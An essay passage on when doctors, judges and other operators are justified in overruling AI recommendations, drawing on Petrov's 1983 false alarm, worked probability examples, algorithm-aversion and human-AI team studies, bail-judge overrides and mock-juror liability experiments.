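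The third step therefore holds in fewer cases than it might seem. Many operators under time pressure have some independent evidence, including general knowledge they acquired long before the alarm, but lack the time to gather more or to think carefully about what they have. The argument is most convincing when the doctor has only a vague impression and the patient fits no known pattern of error.

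### The risk of complying

The fourth step covers only the risk of overruling. But if the alarm is false, the doctor who complies gives a patient dangerous drugs unnecessarily, and she can no more confirm the alarm than refute it. Complying may therefore be a moral risk too.

The obvious reply is that the doctor can cite the system's record to justify complying but has nothing comparable to justify overruling. This works if the record is good enough. Durán and Jongsma write that a doctor is not morally justified in giving a treatment without reliable knowledge that it is likely to benefit the patient. An alarm that is right 30 per cent of the time, like those of the original circulatory-failure system, does not provide such knowledge by itself. Their standard may be too demanding for emergencies, when doctors reasonably give treatments that are probably unnecessary if the alternative is a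 serious risk of death. Even so, the best predictor available can still be too unreliable to justify giving a particular drug.

In that case, the doctor cannot fully justify either choice and has to take the smaller risk. The fourth step then does not support the fifth, because overruling can be risky without being riskier than complying. The argument also needs the premise that the system's record makes complying the better-supported choice. That premise is plausible for the successor system in the imagined hospital, provided its advantage over the doctors is large and the drugs are not too dangerous.

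The argument also requires grounds only when the operator disagrees with the system. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma criticise this pattern in other proposals, because a doctor and a system can agree for different reasons and both be wrong. They cite Rosenbacke and colleagues (2025) on "false confirmation", in which a system's agreement strengthens a doctor's belief in a mistaken decision. They argue that it is unwarranted to demand an explanation for disagreement but not for agreement when it isn't known who is right.

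They go too far here. If two judges are reasonably accurate and make their mistakes independently, they are more likely to be right when they agree, so it makes sense to spend scarce time on their disagreements. False confirmation is a problem because the two judgments are often not independent. A doctor who has already seen the alarm may find signs of circulatory failure because she is looking for them, and her agreement then adds little evidence.

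Doctors also sometimes have options other than complying or overruling. They can compromise, as with the short course of blood thinners in the lung-clot case. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma point out that they can also repeat a test, adjust a dose, change the type of treatment or refer the patient to another specialist. Most of these options take time. A smaller dose might not, and it could reduce the harm from a false alarm while offering some protection if the alarm is true. But a compromise can be the worst choice if half a dose carries most of the danger and little of the benefit.

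### Unjustifiable at the time, and wrong

Suppose the record does favour complying, and the doctor overrules the alarm on only an impression. The patient turns out to be well, and the drugs would have done harm. Her decision had the best result, but it may still have been unreasonable. A person who drives through a red light at night without hitting anyone has still taken a risk she should not have taken.

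Conversely, a doctor may overrule the system for good reasons and lose a patient whom complying would have saved. If moral obligations are to guide people, they have to depend on what people can know when they decide, so this doctor did nothing wrong. To this extent, the argument is right to focus on what the operator can justify "then and there" rather than on the outcome.

The phrase could mean, though, either that the doctor has no adequate reason at the time or that she has one but cannot yet state it. People often respond correctly to things that they can describe only later. A doctor might overrule the alarm because something about the patient reassures her, and realise an hour later that it was the patient's warm hands and clear speech. She had evidence when she decided, but would have struggled to present it to a colleague.

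Only the first meaning supports an obligation to comply. A doctor who has only three minutes will often be unable to explain herself in that time. The second meaning still matters because doctors answer to patients, but a doctor should be wary of relying on it. People are good at inventing reasons afterwards, so an explanation that first appears an hour later may not be her actual reason.

The reason to follow the system is also only prima facie, so it creates an obligation only if no competing reason outweighs it. A doctor who cannot check the alarm has no evidence that it is false, but may have other reasons not to act on it. If the patient has clearly refused the drug, the doctor has no obligation to give it, however accurate the alarm may be.

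### An obligation that saves patients

If the system is better than the doctor, requiring her to comply with it will usually save more patients than letting her follow her impressions. Calling her dependence harmful can then seem perverse. Doctors already have duties to use effective treatments and follow sound protocols, and few people think these duties harm the profession. Doctors' freedom to decide is meant to help patients, so protecting it would be hard to defend if patients died as a result.

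Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven define harmful dependence by the obligation it creates, and do not require that any patient be worse off. They are also concerned about the status of medical professionals. A doctor may have to comply with an AI system without being able to judge whether she should, but she still gives the drug and speaks to the family. She is then responsible for a decision that she had no real opportunity to make.

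Whether this amounts to harm depends on the comparison. Compared with the same ward without the alarm, the doctor may have lost some independence, but her patients are more likely to survive, and most doctors would presumably accept that trade. She and her patients are worse off than they would be if she also had a quick way to check the alarm, because she could then catch some of its errors. The case for calling this harm is strongest when the hospital could realistically have provided such a check but did not. If no better arrangement is possible, the dependence is regrettable, but it is odd to call it harmful on balance.

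Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven look for the remedy in the design of the niche, which fits this reading. Their case therefore requires only that the hospital should have reasons for leaving the doctor with no alternative. One can accept their case and still think she should comply tonight.

Some statements of principle allow for such cases. The Montreal Declaration (2018), which Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma quote, calls for a human being to make a free and informed final decision in matters affecting a person's life, but only "where time and circumstance permit". In the imagined case, the doctor can still make a free decision, but time and circumstance do not permit an informed one.

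### Stanislav Petrov's decision

The best-known case of overruling a warning system occurred on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre of Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting nuclear attacks. According to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks before the system reported that five missiles had been launched from the United States. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, based on an interview 30 years later, he recalled a siren, a red screen with the word "launch", and an alert whose reliability the system rated as "highest".

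Petrov judged the alarm false and told his superiors so, although accounts differ on exactly what he reported and when. No missiles arrived. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

Petrov was in something close to an artificial epistemic niche. He could not inspect the satellites' calculations, and he told the BBC that there was no rule about how long he could think, but that every second of delay used up valuable time. Still, he had his own reasons to doubt the warning. According to Physics Today, he thought an American attack would have begun with a barrage of missiles, he doubted the satellite technology, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual.

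These grounds differ in strength. Petrov's expectation that a real attack would be a barrage was independent evidence against an attack, since a country that launches only five missiles invites a devastating reply without disabling its enemy. It was not proof, because a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders or communications might have been the start of a larger attack. His doubts about the satellites were a reason to distrust the source of the alarm. The system was new, and no nuclear warning system has a record of correct alarms about real attacks, so it largely lacked one of Durán and Jongsma's indicators of reliability. The rating of "highest" on the screen could not make up for this, because it came from the same system.

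The radar's silence is harder to assess. Ground radar cannot detect missiles below the horizon, so it would have picked them up only some minutes after launch. Until then, it would have shown nothing whether or not the attack was real. Its silence became evidence as time passed, but could not have supported a decision made in the first moments. According to an account in the National Security Archive, Petrov could relax only after the supposed missiles would have hit, about 23 minutes later. He evidently knew that he was acting on a probability.

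The consequences of the two possible mistakes also supported Petrov's decision. A false report of an attack might have led to a nuclear war. The BBC describes a retaliatory strike as almost certain in the climate of 1983. That may be too strong, because Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate and could have waited for the radar. If the attack had been real, his silence would not have caused it, but might have left Soviet leaders less time to respond. Complying was the greater moral risk for Petrov because a false report could do much more harm than a delay, so even incomplete grounds could justify refusing to endorse the alarm.

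There is a serious case against him. His job was to register and report launches, and other people had the authority and perhaps the information to decide what to do. If every duty officer had felt free to dismiss alerts, the Soviet Union might have missed a real attack. But this is a reason to pass on the alert along with his doubts, not to present it as a confirmed attack. If he promptly told his superiors that the system had given an alarm and that he believed it was false, he largely met this objection.

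Complying would also have protected Petrov from criticism, but that would not have made it right. In a BBC interview reproduced in the AI Incident Database, he said that nobody would have objected if he had passed the report on.

Petrov was lucky in some respects. He happened to be the officer on duty, and he told *The Washington Post* that he had "a funny feeling in my gut", which another officer might not have had. But he also had a reason to doubt the alarm. He could have stated it at the time in one sentence, and it would have been a good reason even if the missiles had been real. He was justified, though his evidence left him uncertain.

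Petrov's case is therefore consistent with the argument about moral risk, which allows operators to overrule on independent grounds. It shows that an operator with minutes to decide and no way to inspect the system can still have such grounds, drawn from what he already knows. Petrov knew how a nuclear war was expected to begin, just as a doctor may know how brain surgery affects lactate levels.

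Petrov is famous because he was right, so his case does not show that people generally do well to trust their doubts. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma recall the 2015 accident on the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, an English theme park, in which a person overruled a computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. People who override a safety system usually have some reason to think it mistaken, and Petrov's one good decision cannot establish how often such reasons are correct.

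## When overruling improves the decision

How often an operator's doubts turn out to be correct depends on how accurate the operator and the system both are. Suppose a system judges correctly whether a patient needs treatment with probability a, and a doctor does so with probability b. Patients who need treatment are as common as patients who do not, the system and the doctor are each equally accurate with both groups, and they make their mistakes independently. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, and the chance that it is the system is:

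(1 − a)b / [(1 − a)b + a(1 − b)]

If the system is right 95 per cent of the time and the doctor 80 per cent, in 100 cases, on average, only the doctor is right in 4 and only the system is right in 19. The system is therefore wrong in 4 of their 23 disagreements, or about 17 per cent.

The doctor may still do better to overrule the system if one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose the system recommends no treatment and she wants to treat. For every 4 patients whom treatment would help, 19 would receive it needlessly, so overruling is better only if a missed case is more than 4.75 times as bad as a needless treatment. If the system is right 99 per cent of the time, her chance of being right falls to about 4 per cent, and a missed case has to be more than 24.75 times as bad.

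The same ratios apply in reverse when the system recommends treatment. If a missed case is ten times as bad as a needless treatment, the doctor should overrule the 95 per cent system when it recommends no treatment, but never when it recommends treatment. She should follow the 99 per cent system whatever it recommends. If the two mistakes are equally bad, she should overrule either system only for kinds of patient she judges more accurately than it does.

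### Shared errors, base rates and unseen cues

The doctor and the system may go wrong on the same patients, for example because both rely on the same faulty blood test. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in one case in a hundred. Suppose instead that both are wrong in four cases in a hundred. Each is as accurate as before, but the doctor now catches only one of the system's five errors and is still wrong on her own in 16 cases. Her disagreement is therefore much weaker evidence that the system is wrong.

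The share of patients who need treatment (the base rate) also matters. If only one in ten needs it, a recommendation not to treat is probably right before anyone examines the patient, and the doctor's disagreement does little to change that. But her disagreement makes a recommendation to treat much more doubtful. Among a thousand patients, the system will wrongly recommend treatment and the doctor will rightly oppose it in 36 cases, while the system will rightly recommend it and she will wrongly oppose it in only 19. If the two mistakes are equally bad, she should therefore overrule the system when she disagrees with a recommendation to treat, even though it is the better judge overall. Developers can reduce this problem by raising the score at which the system recommends treatment.

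The doctor may also notice something that neither the system nor her first judgment took into account. How much this helps depends on how much more often she would see it when the system is wrong than when it is right. If she would see it ten times as often when the system is wrong, then seeing it multiplies the odds that the system is wrong by ten.

The table applies each change separately to the first example, in which the system recommends no treatment and the doctor disagrees.

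| Assumption | Chance that the system is wrong | How many times as bad a missed case must be for overruling to pay |
|---|---|---|
| System right 95% of the time, doctor 80% | 17% | More than 4.75 |
| System right 99% of the time | 4% | More than 24.75 |
| Both wrong in four cases in a hundred | 6% | More than 16 |
| One patient in ten needs treatment | 2% | More than 42.75 |
| Unseen cue, ten times as common when the system is wrong | 68% | More than 0.475 |

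Brain surgery was a cue of this kind for the original circulatory-failure system. The odds that an alarm was right were nearly five times lower in neurosurgical patients than in others. Suppose the successor's alarms are right 90 per cent of the time in other patients, and that brain surgery lowers the odds by the same factor. An alarm for a neurosurgical patient is then right about 65 per cent of the time. If giving needless drugs is as bad as missing a failure, the doctor should still give the drugs. But overruling the alarm is justified if needless drugs are more than about twice as bad as a missed failure, whereas in other patients they would have to be more than nine times as bad. An impression that the patient looks well might be almost as common when the alarm is true as when it is false, and would then hardly change the odds.

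Specialists do not always handle these considerations well. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists AI predictions, contextual information that the AI lacked, or both. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. In the example, a doctor who wrongly assumed this independence would put the chance that the system is wrong at 17 per cent when it is really 6. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct such mistakes, it is usually better to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to a radiologist with AI help.

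### How readily people reject a better judge

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount or overrule a system that does better than one's own judgment. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school and predicted how well real students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions more accurately. Some participants first saw how 15 of the model's forecasts had turned out. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

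Across the studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. For example, a driver may stop trusting a satnav that picks a slow route, but few drivers stop trusting themselves after making the same error.

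These participants had to use one source for all the official forecasts, so they could not follow the model for eight students and overrule it for two, as an operator can. The experiments are good evidence that people sometimes reject a better source altogether, but they provide little evidence about how well people pick the individual cases in which to reject it.

More recent reviews find that aversion to AI is modest and depends on the situation. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from consumer experiments and found an average aversion of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that this aversion is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes a review of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and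 saw no need to tailor the decision to the individual. Otherwise, they preferred a human.

Much of this research concerns people deciding whether they want a machine to serve them. A patient may prefer a human doctor for reasons unrelated to accuracy, which is different from a doctor rejecting a machine's diagnosis. Emanuel and his co-authors claim, according to Medical Economics, that aversion is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. Two of the four authors have financial interests in medical AI, but older research supports their claim. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people with more expertise relied less on an algorithm and performed worse.

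The direction of an error can also affect whether people correct it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from a colleague or an AI system. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct. The mark was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave their own mark.

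Teachers corrected overly harsh marks less when the marks carried an AI label. Their final marks were an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark with the human label and 1.59 points with the AI label, a gap about 14 per cent larger. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues put the label's effect at 0.30 points, which gives their headline figure of a 22 per cent larger gap. When the original mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

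Explaining the result to Monash Business School, Megalokonomou said of AI, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The experiment offers only weak support for this explanation. Teachers gave their opinions of the grader after marking, so some may have been justifying their marks. They also rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both versions, though by a smaller margin in the harsh one.

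The teachers' performance under both labels is at least as worrying. Teachers who left the mark alone would have had a gap of three points, and those who counted the correct answers would have had none. The average gap was between 1.4 and 1.9 points in all four groups, so many teachers failed to correct the error fully even though they had the evidence in front of them and no need to distrust their own judgment. Some may have used other criteria, since several commented that they take illness or learning difficulties into account, but the exercise gave no such information about the student.

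### When people and systems work together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output.

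People and AI together did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with work by Cabrera and others, who used the same design for several tasks. People were 55 per cent accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI's advice 69 per cent. On images of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent.

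In the bird task, people evidently kept many of their own correct answers and accepted the AI's when their own were wrong. They were much worse at this with hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, operators are worst at choosing which recommendations to overrule when the system is much better than they are. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

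The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and AI has since overtaken people at more of the tasks operators oversee. Medical Economics cites a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, while a group of 20 doctors did so in 15.9 per cent of the 302 they reviewed. It also quotes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone.

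That finding does not mean doctors always make a good system worse. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, doctors with AI help did not differ significantly from the AI alone, but the estimate was so imprecise that either could have been much better. Studies also define effectiveness inconsistently, according to *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies by Strong, Rogers and colleagues.

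People may improve on an AI's work more when they can revise it than when they can only accept or reject it. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals rated explanations about end-of-life care for medical validity. An estimated 85 per cent of AI drafts revised by doctors scored at least 4, compared with 65 per cent of explanations by doctors alone and 53 per cent of those by AI alone. A doctor can correct one sentence of a draft and keep the rest, but has fewer ways to improve a recommendation to give or withhold a drug.

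Organizations can also use human judgment without letting people choose when to overrule the system. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that statistically combining independent human and AI judgments has a well-documented advantage over using either alone. For example, a hospital could record a doctor's estimate of the risk before she sees the system's, then calculate a weighted average of the two. The result would still draw on the doctor's knowledge, but her confidence at the time would not determine how much weight her estimate received.

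### Stopping dangerous advice in intensive care

People are good at catching some kinds of error, which averages over many kinds can hide. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the doctor chose doses of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw a recommendation supposedly from an AI system and could change the doses. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

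The doctors said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. Festor and colleagues also report a figure of 92 per cent for the unsafe ones, which includes cases where doctors would not have stopped the treatment themselves but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. In a real emergency, that colleague might not be available.

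About six in ten of the doctors' stops were correct, but only because a third of the recommendations were unsafe. If only one recommendation in a hundred were unsafe and the doctors behaved the same way, fewer than 3 per cent of their stops would be correct. Stopping would then do more good than harm only if an unsafe dose did at least 35 times as much harm as a needless stop. That is quite possible for an extreme overdose, since a doctor who stops a safe recommendation will usually prescribe another reasonable dose, and the doctors' own doses for the same patient varied widely. But if the system had found better doses than doctors normally choose, each needless stop would deprive a patient of a better dose.

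The conditions favoured the doctors. There was no time pressure and the errors were extreme. The doctors had also examined the patient and chosen a dose before seeing the advice, so they had an independent judgment to compare it with, unlike a doctor who hears an alarm before reaching the bed. Eye-tracking, which worked for half the doctors, showed that they looked longer at the AI screen when the advice was unsafe but did not look more at the patient's chart or monitor, so they may have recognised the danger from what they already knew. For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse tried three times to change each doctor's mind. Two junior doctors who had stopped the recommendation then agreed to let it go ahead.

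A doctor who stops a bad recommendation still has to find a good alternative. In the worked example there were only two options, so rejecting the wrong one was enough. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants saw an AI model's two leading answers to questions on which it had low confidence. When the model's suggestion was wrong, 61 per cent of participants adopted it, and those who rejected it were right only 28.9 per cent of the time. Counting rejected errors would therefore greatly overstate how much overruling improved the decisions.

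### Judges who overrule risk scores

Some of the best evidence on real overrides comes from bail judges. In many American courts, a risk score estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime if released before trial, and it may come with a recommendation to release or detain. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on these scores and write the system's prediction as f(X) and the judge's as g(X, U, ε). X is the recorded information, such as age and criminal history. U is relevant information that only the judge has, and ε is noise, such as the judge's tiredness or the defendant's manner in court. Overruling improves the decision if the benefit of the judge's use of U outweighs the errors caused by ε, and worsens it if the errors are greater.

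Judges have plenty of room to improve on the scores. Six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on the scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect prediction), well below the near-perfect systems in the worked example. Judges also often overrule the tools. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, they followed the recommendation about 70 per cent of the time. Receiving the recommendation did not significantly change how often they released people who reoffended or detained people who would not have. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, and see no evidence that judges rely on them too much.

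An effect that is small on average can be large in marginal cases. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied courts where bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Following recommendations more often does not necessarily improve results. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in defendants' misconduct.

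Researchers can't tell whether overrides improve decisions without knowing what detained defendants would have done if released, which nobody can observe. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated it for a large city where cases were assigned to judges more or less at random. Lenient judges released the sort of defendants whom stricter judges detained, so their cases gave some indication of how those defendants would have behaved. The researchers then compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share, so that a judge's preference for leniency didn't count as a mistake.

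Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than choosing at random whom to release against its advice. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that there were 62 judges, so this group contains only about six people.

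Successful and unsuccessful judges used the recorded information in much the same way, but differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. The unsuccessful judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors, which predict more. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on bail. In a survey, the successful judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the others attached more to demographic factors such as race.

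Angelova and colleagues call this evidence on the judges' behaviour suggestive, and the results may not carry over to every court. Bail is a relatively simple case because the law requires these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge passing sentence must also consider what punishment the crime deserves, so a departure from a risk score may reflect a different aim rather than a bad prediction.

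Results from other fields are also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite one study that found that managers who often overruled a hiring test hired worse employees, and another that found no measurable justification for most of doctors' departures from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat. But they also cite evidence that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know when the guidelines do not apply.

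The successful judges would be hard to pick out in advance. They had about as much experience as the others and overruled the algorithm about as often, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The judges also could not easily find out which group they belonged to, because a judge who wrongly detains someone never sees that the person would have stayed out of trouble.

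## What overruling costs the operator in court and at work

The opposite mistake is much easier to see. If a judge overrules a risk score and releases a defendant who then commits a violent crime, newspapers may report both the crime and the score. The harm to the victim is a moral cost of the decision, while the damage to the judge's reputation is a personal cost, like the lawsuits and disciplinary proceedings a doctor may face.

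The moral and personal risks of overruling an AI system often go together, because courts and employers mostly punish people for decisions that hurt someone. But one can change without the other. If a hospital promises to pay all damages claims against its doctors, a doctor who overrules an alarm faces less personal risk, but her patient is in as much danger as before.

Operators can easily mistake a risk to themselves for a moral reason not to overrule an AI system. A doctor who thinks "I could never justify overruling this alarm" may mean that she has no good reason to expose the patient to the danger, or that she couldn't defend her decision in court. Stroud, Curtis and colleagues (2025), in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 42 American psychiatrists and family doctors about hypothetical AI tools, including one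 that flags patients at risk of suicide. One family doctor imagined talking to a flagged patient, sensing no immediate danger, and then losing the patient to suicide. The doctor wondered whether the flag would create liability. That is a reasonable concern, but liability doesn't affect whether the patient is in danger.

Fear of a lawsuit can be a useful moral guide. In negligence cases, courts ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, which is close to what a conscientious doctor asks herself. The fear becomes a poor guide if the people judging her would respond to something other than how careful she was.

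### How jurors judge a doctor who rejects AI advice

Legal scholars used to worry mainly about doctors who followed AI advice. Price and others argued in 2019 that malpractice law favours standard care, so a doctor who accepted an unusual recommendation would face extra legal risk. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this on American adults, as potential jurors, in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

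Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI system about a chemotherapy dose. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large. The doctor gave either the recommended dose or the other one, and the patient was harmed in every version. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

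Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with a new American sample and two German ones. The table gives the average ratings.

| AI recommendation and doctor's response | US public, 2020 (1,356 people) | US public, 2023 (1,202) | German doctors, 2023–24 (248) | German public, 2023 (1,358) |
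|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, doctor complied | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, doctor overruled | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Unusual dose, doctor complied | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, doctor overruled | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

In 2020, doctors who overruled a standard recommendation scored 1.90 points lower than those who complied with it. But they had also given an unusual dose, which jurors might dislike in itself. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the advice. Whether that dose was standard or unusual, doctors scored 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it than if the AI had recommended the other. Giving the standard dose instead of the unusual one raised the score by only 0.68 points, whether the doctor had complied or overruled. These jurors therefore gave the AI's support more weight than standard practice,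 contrary to what Price and others had feared.

The same calculation for the American sample of 2023 gives 0.42 points for the AI's support and 0.29 for standard care. Tacconelli and colleagues call this a replication, and the four ratings were in the same order. But the penalty for overruling a standard recommendation shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71, or from more than one standard deviation to less than half of one. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, or the researchers may have reached a different kind of participant.

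Tacconelli and colleagues found complying and overruling "statistically equivalent" in all three of their samples when the AI recommended the unusual dose. They had decided in advance to count the two as equivalent if the difference was clearly smaller than half a standard deviation, or roughly 0.7 to 0.8 points. That margin is wide enough to include the 0.51-point penalty that the German public imposed for overruling a standard recommendation, which the researchers treat as a real effect. A doctor who overrules unusual advice may therefore still be at a modest legal disadvantage.

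### Courts that rely on experts

American jurors usually weigh the testimony of experts hired by the two sides, whereas German judges appoint independent medical experts, whose opinion often decides the case. Tacconelli and colleagues therefore recruited doctors from four German university hospitals and asked them to assess the chemotherapy case as medical experts. They used the German public as a comparison to separate the effect of medical training from that of nationality.

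The German doctors were more lenient than either country's public, but they too rated a colleague 0.72 points lower (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 1.30) for overruling a standard recommendation. They rated accepting the unusual dose as highly as accepting the standard one, whereas the German public rated it 0.44 points lower. In Germany, then, the experts gave the AI more weight than the public did, though one might have expected the reverse. The evidence is thin, with only about 60 doctors for each version, and Tacconelli and colleagues acknowledge that hospital doctors may lack the experience of those who advise courts.

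No participant in either experiment had to decide whether the doctor should pay damages. In the later experiment, even the lowest average rating was on the reasonable side of the scale, so the penalty for overruling might change the outcome of a close case but not a clear one. Participants also heard no witnesses and did not deliberate. They judged a treatment plan for cancer, and Tacconelli and colleagues warn that time pressure might change such judgments. Jurors might forgive an intensive-care doctor who had only three minutes, or they might think the lack of time was why she should have trusted the alarm.

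### Radiologists who find less than the software

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and others in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, half did when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

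Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic, but the jurors also had sounder reasons to be harsh. If the software found the bleed, the scan must have contained signs of it, whereas jurors who heard nothing about AI could only guess whether anyone could have seen it. The warning also gave the radiologist more reason to look again.

Jurors cannot tell from one case how many of the AI's warnings are false. Radiologists who rightly dismiss a warning do not end up in court, because the patient has no missed bleed to sue over. Bernstein's team found that information about the software's errors made jurors more sympathetic to the radiologist. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third once jurors learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. For a doctor who dismissed a warning, the useful figure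 would be how often the warnings are right, ideally in patients like the one in the case.

The same group later varied how the radiologist worked. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. Nearly 75 per cent found a breach of duty when the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the warning, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had first read it alone and then again after the warning.

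The radiologist's mistake and the patient's irreversible brain damage were the same in both versions, but a different procedure lowered the legal risk by more than 20 percentage points. There is a good case for that procedure, since a first reading gives the radiologist a judgment that the software has not influenced. But a hurried second reading might look just as good in the file without helping the patient. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would protect radiologists when the AI has also missed the abnormality.

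Patients may penalise a radiologist for overruling an AI before anyone knows which was right. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 American adults to imagine being screened for lung cancer. In one version, the AI measured a nodule at 9 millimetres, put the risk of cancer at 5 to 15 per cent and recommended further imaging at once. The radiologist measured the nodule at 7 millimetres, put the risk at 1 to 2 per cent and recommended another scan in six months. Other participants read that the two had agreed on the lower risk, that the radiologist had put the risk higher than the AI did, or that no AI was involved.

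Participants' agreement with the radiologist averaged 4.01 on a six-point scale when the radiologist recommended less testing than the AI, and between 4.55 and 4.63 in the other versions. They also rated that radiologist lower as a doctor, at 6.8 out of 10 compared with about 7.5. On average, participants did not judge radiologists more harshly for recommending more testing than the AI, although those who generally prefer to avoid medical treatment agreed with them less.

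Patients' choices also shifted. When a radiologist alone gave a low-risk reading, 37 per cent of participants wanted further imaging immediately, compared with 52 per cent when the AI disagreed with that reading. This reaction is somewhat sensible, because a second opinion that puts the risk several times higher is a reason to worry. Participants' lower opinion of the radiologist is harder to defend, since they had no evidence that the AI was the better judge.

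### Whether ignoring a better system is negligent

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, considers how English courts should respond if a patient's lawyer argues that a doctor was negligent simply because she did not follow an AI system known to be more accurate than doctors. These courts generally ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did, a test from the 1957 case *Bolam*. Since *Bolitho* in 1997, that opinion must also withstand logical scrutiny.

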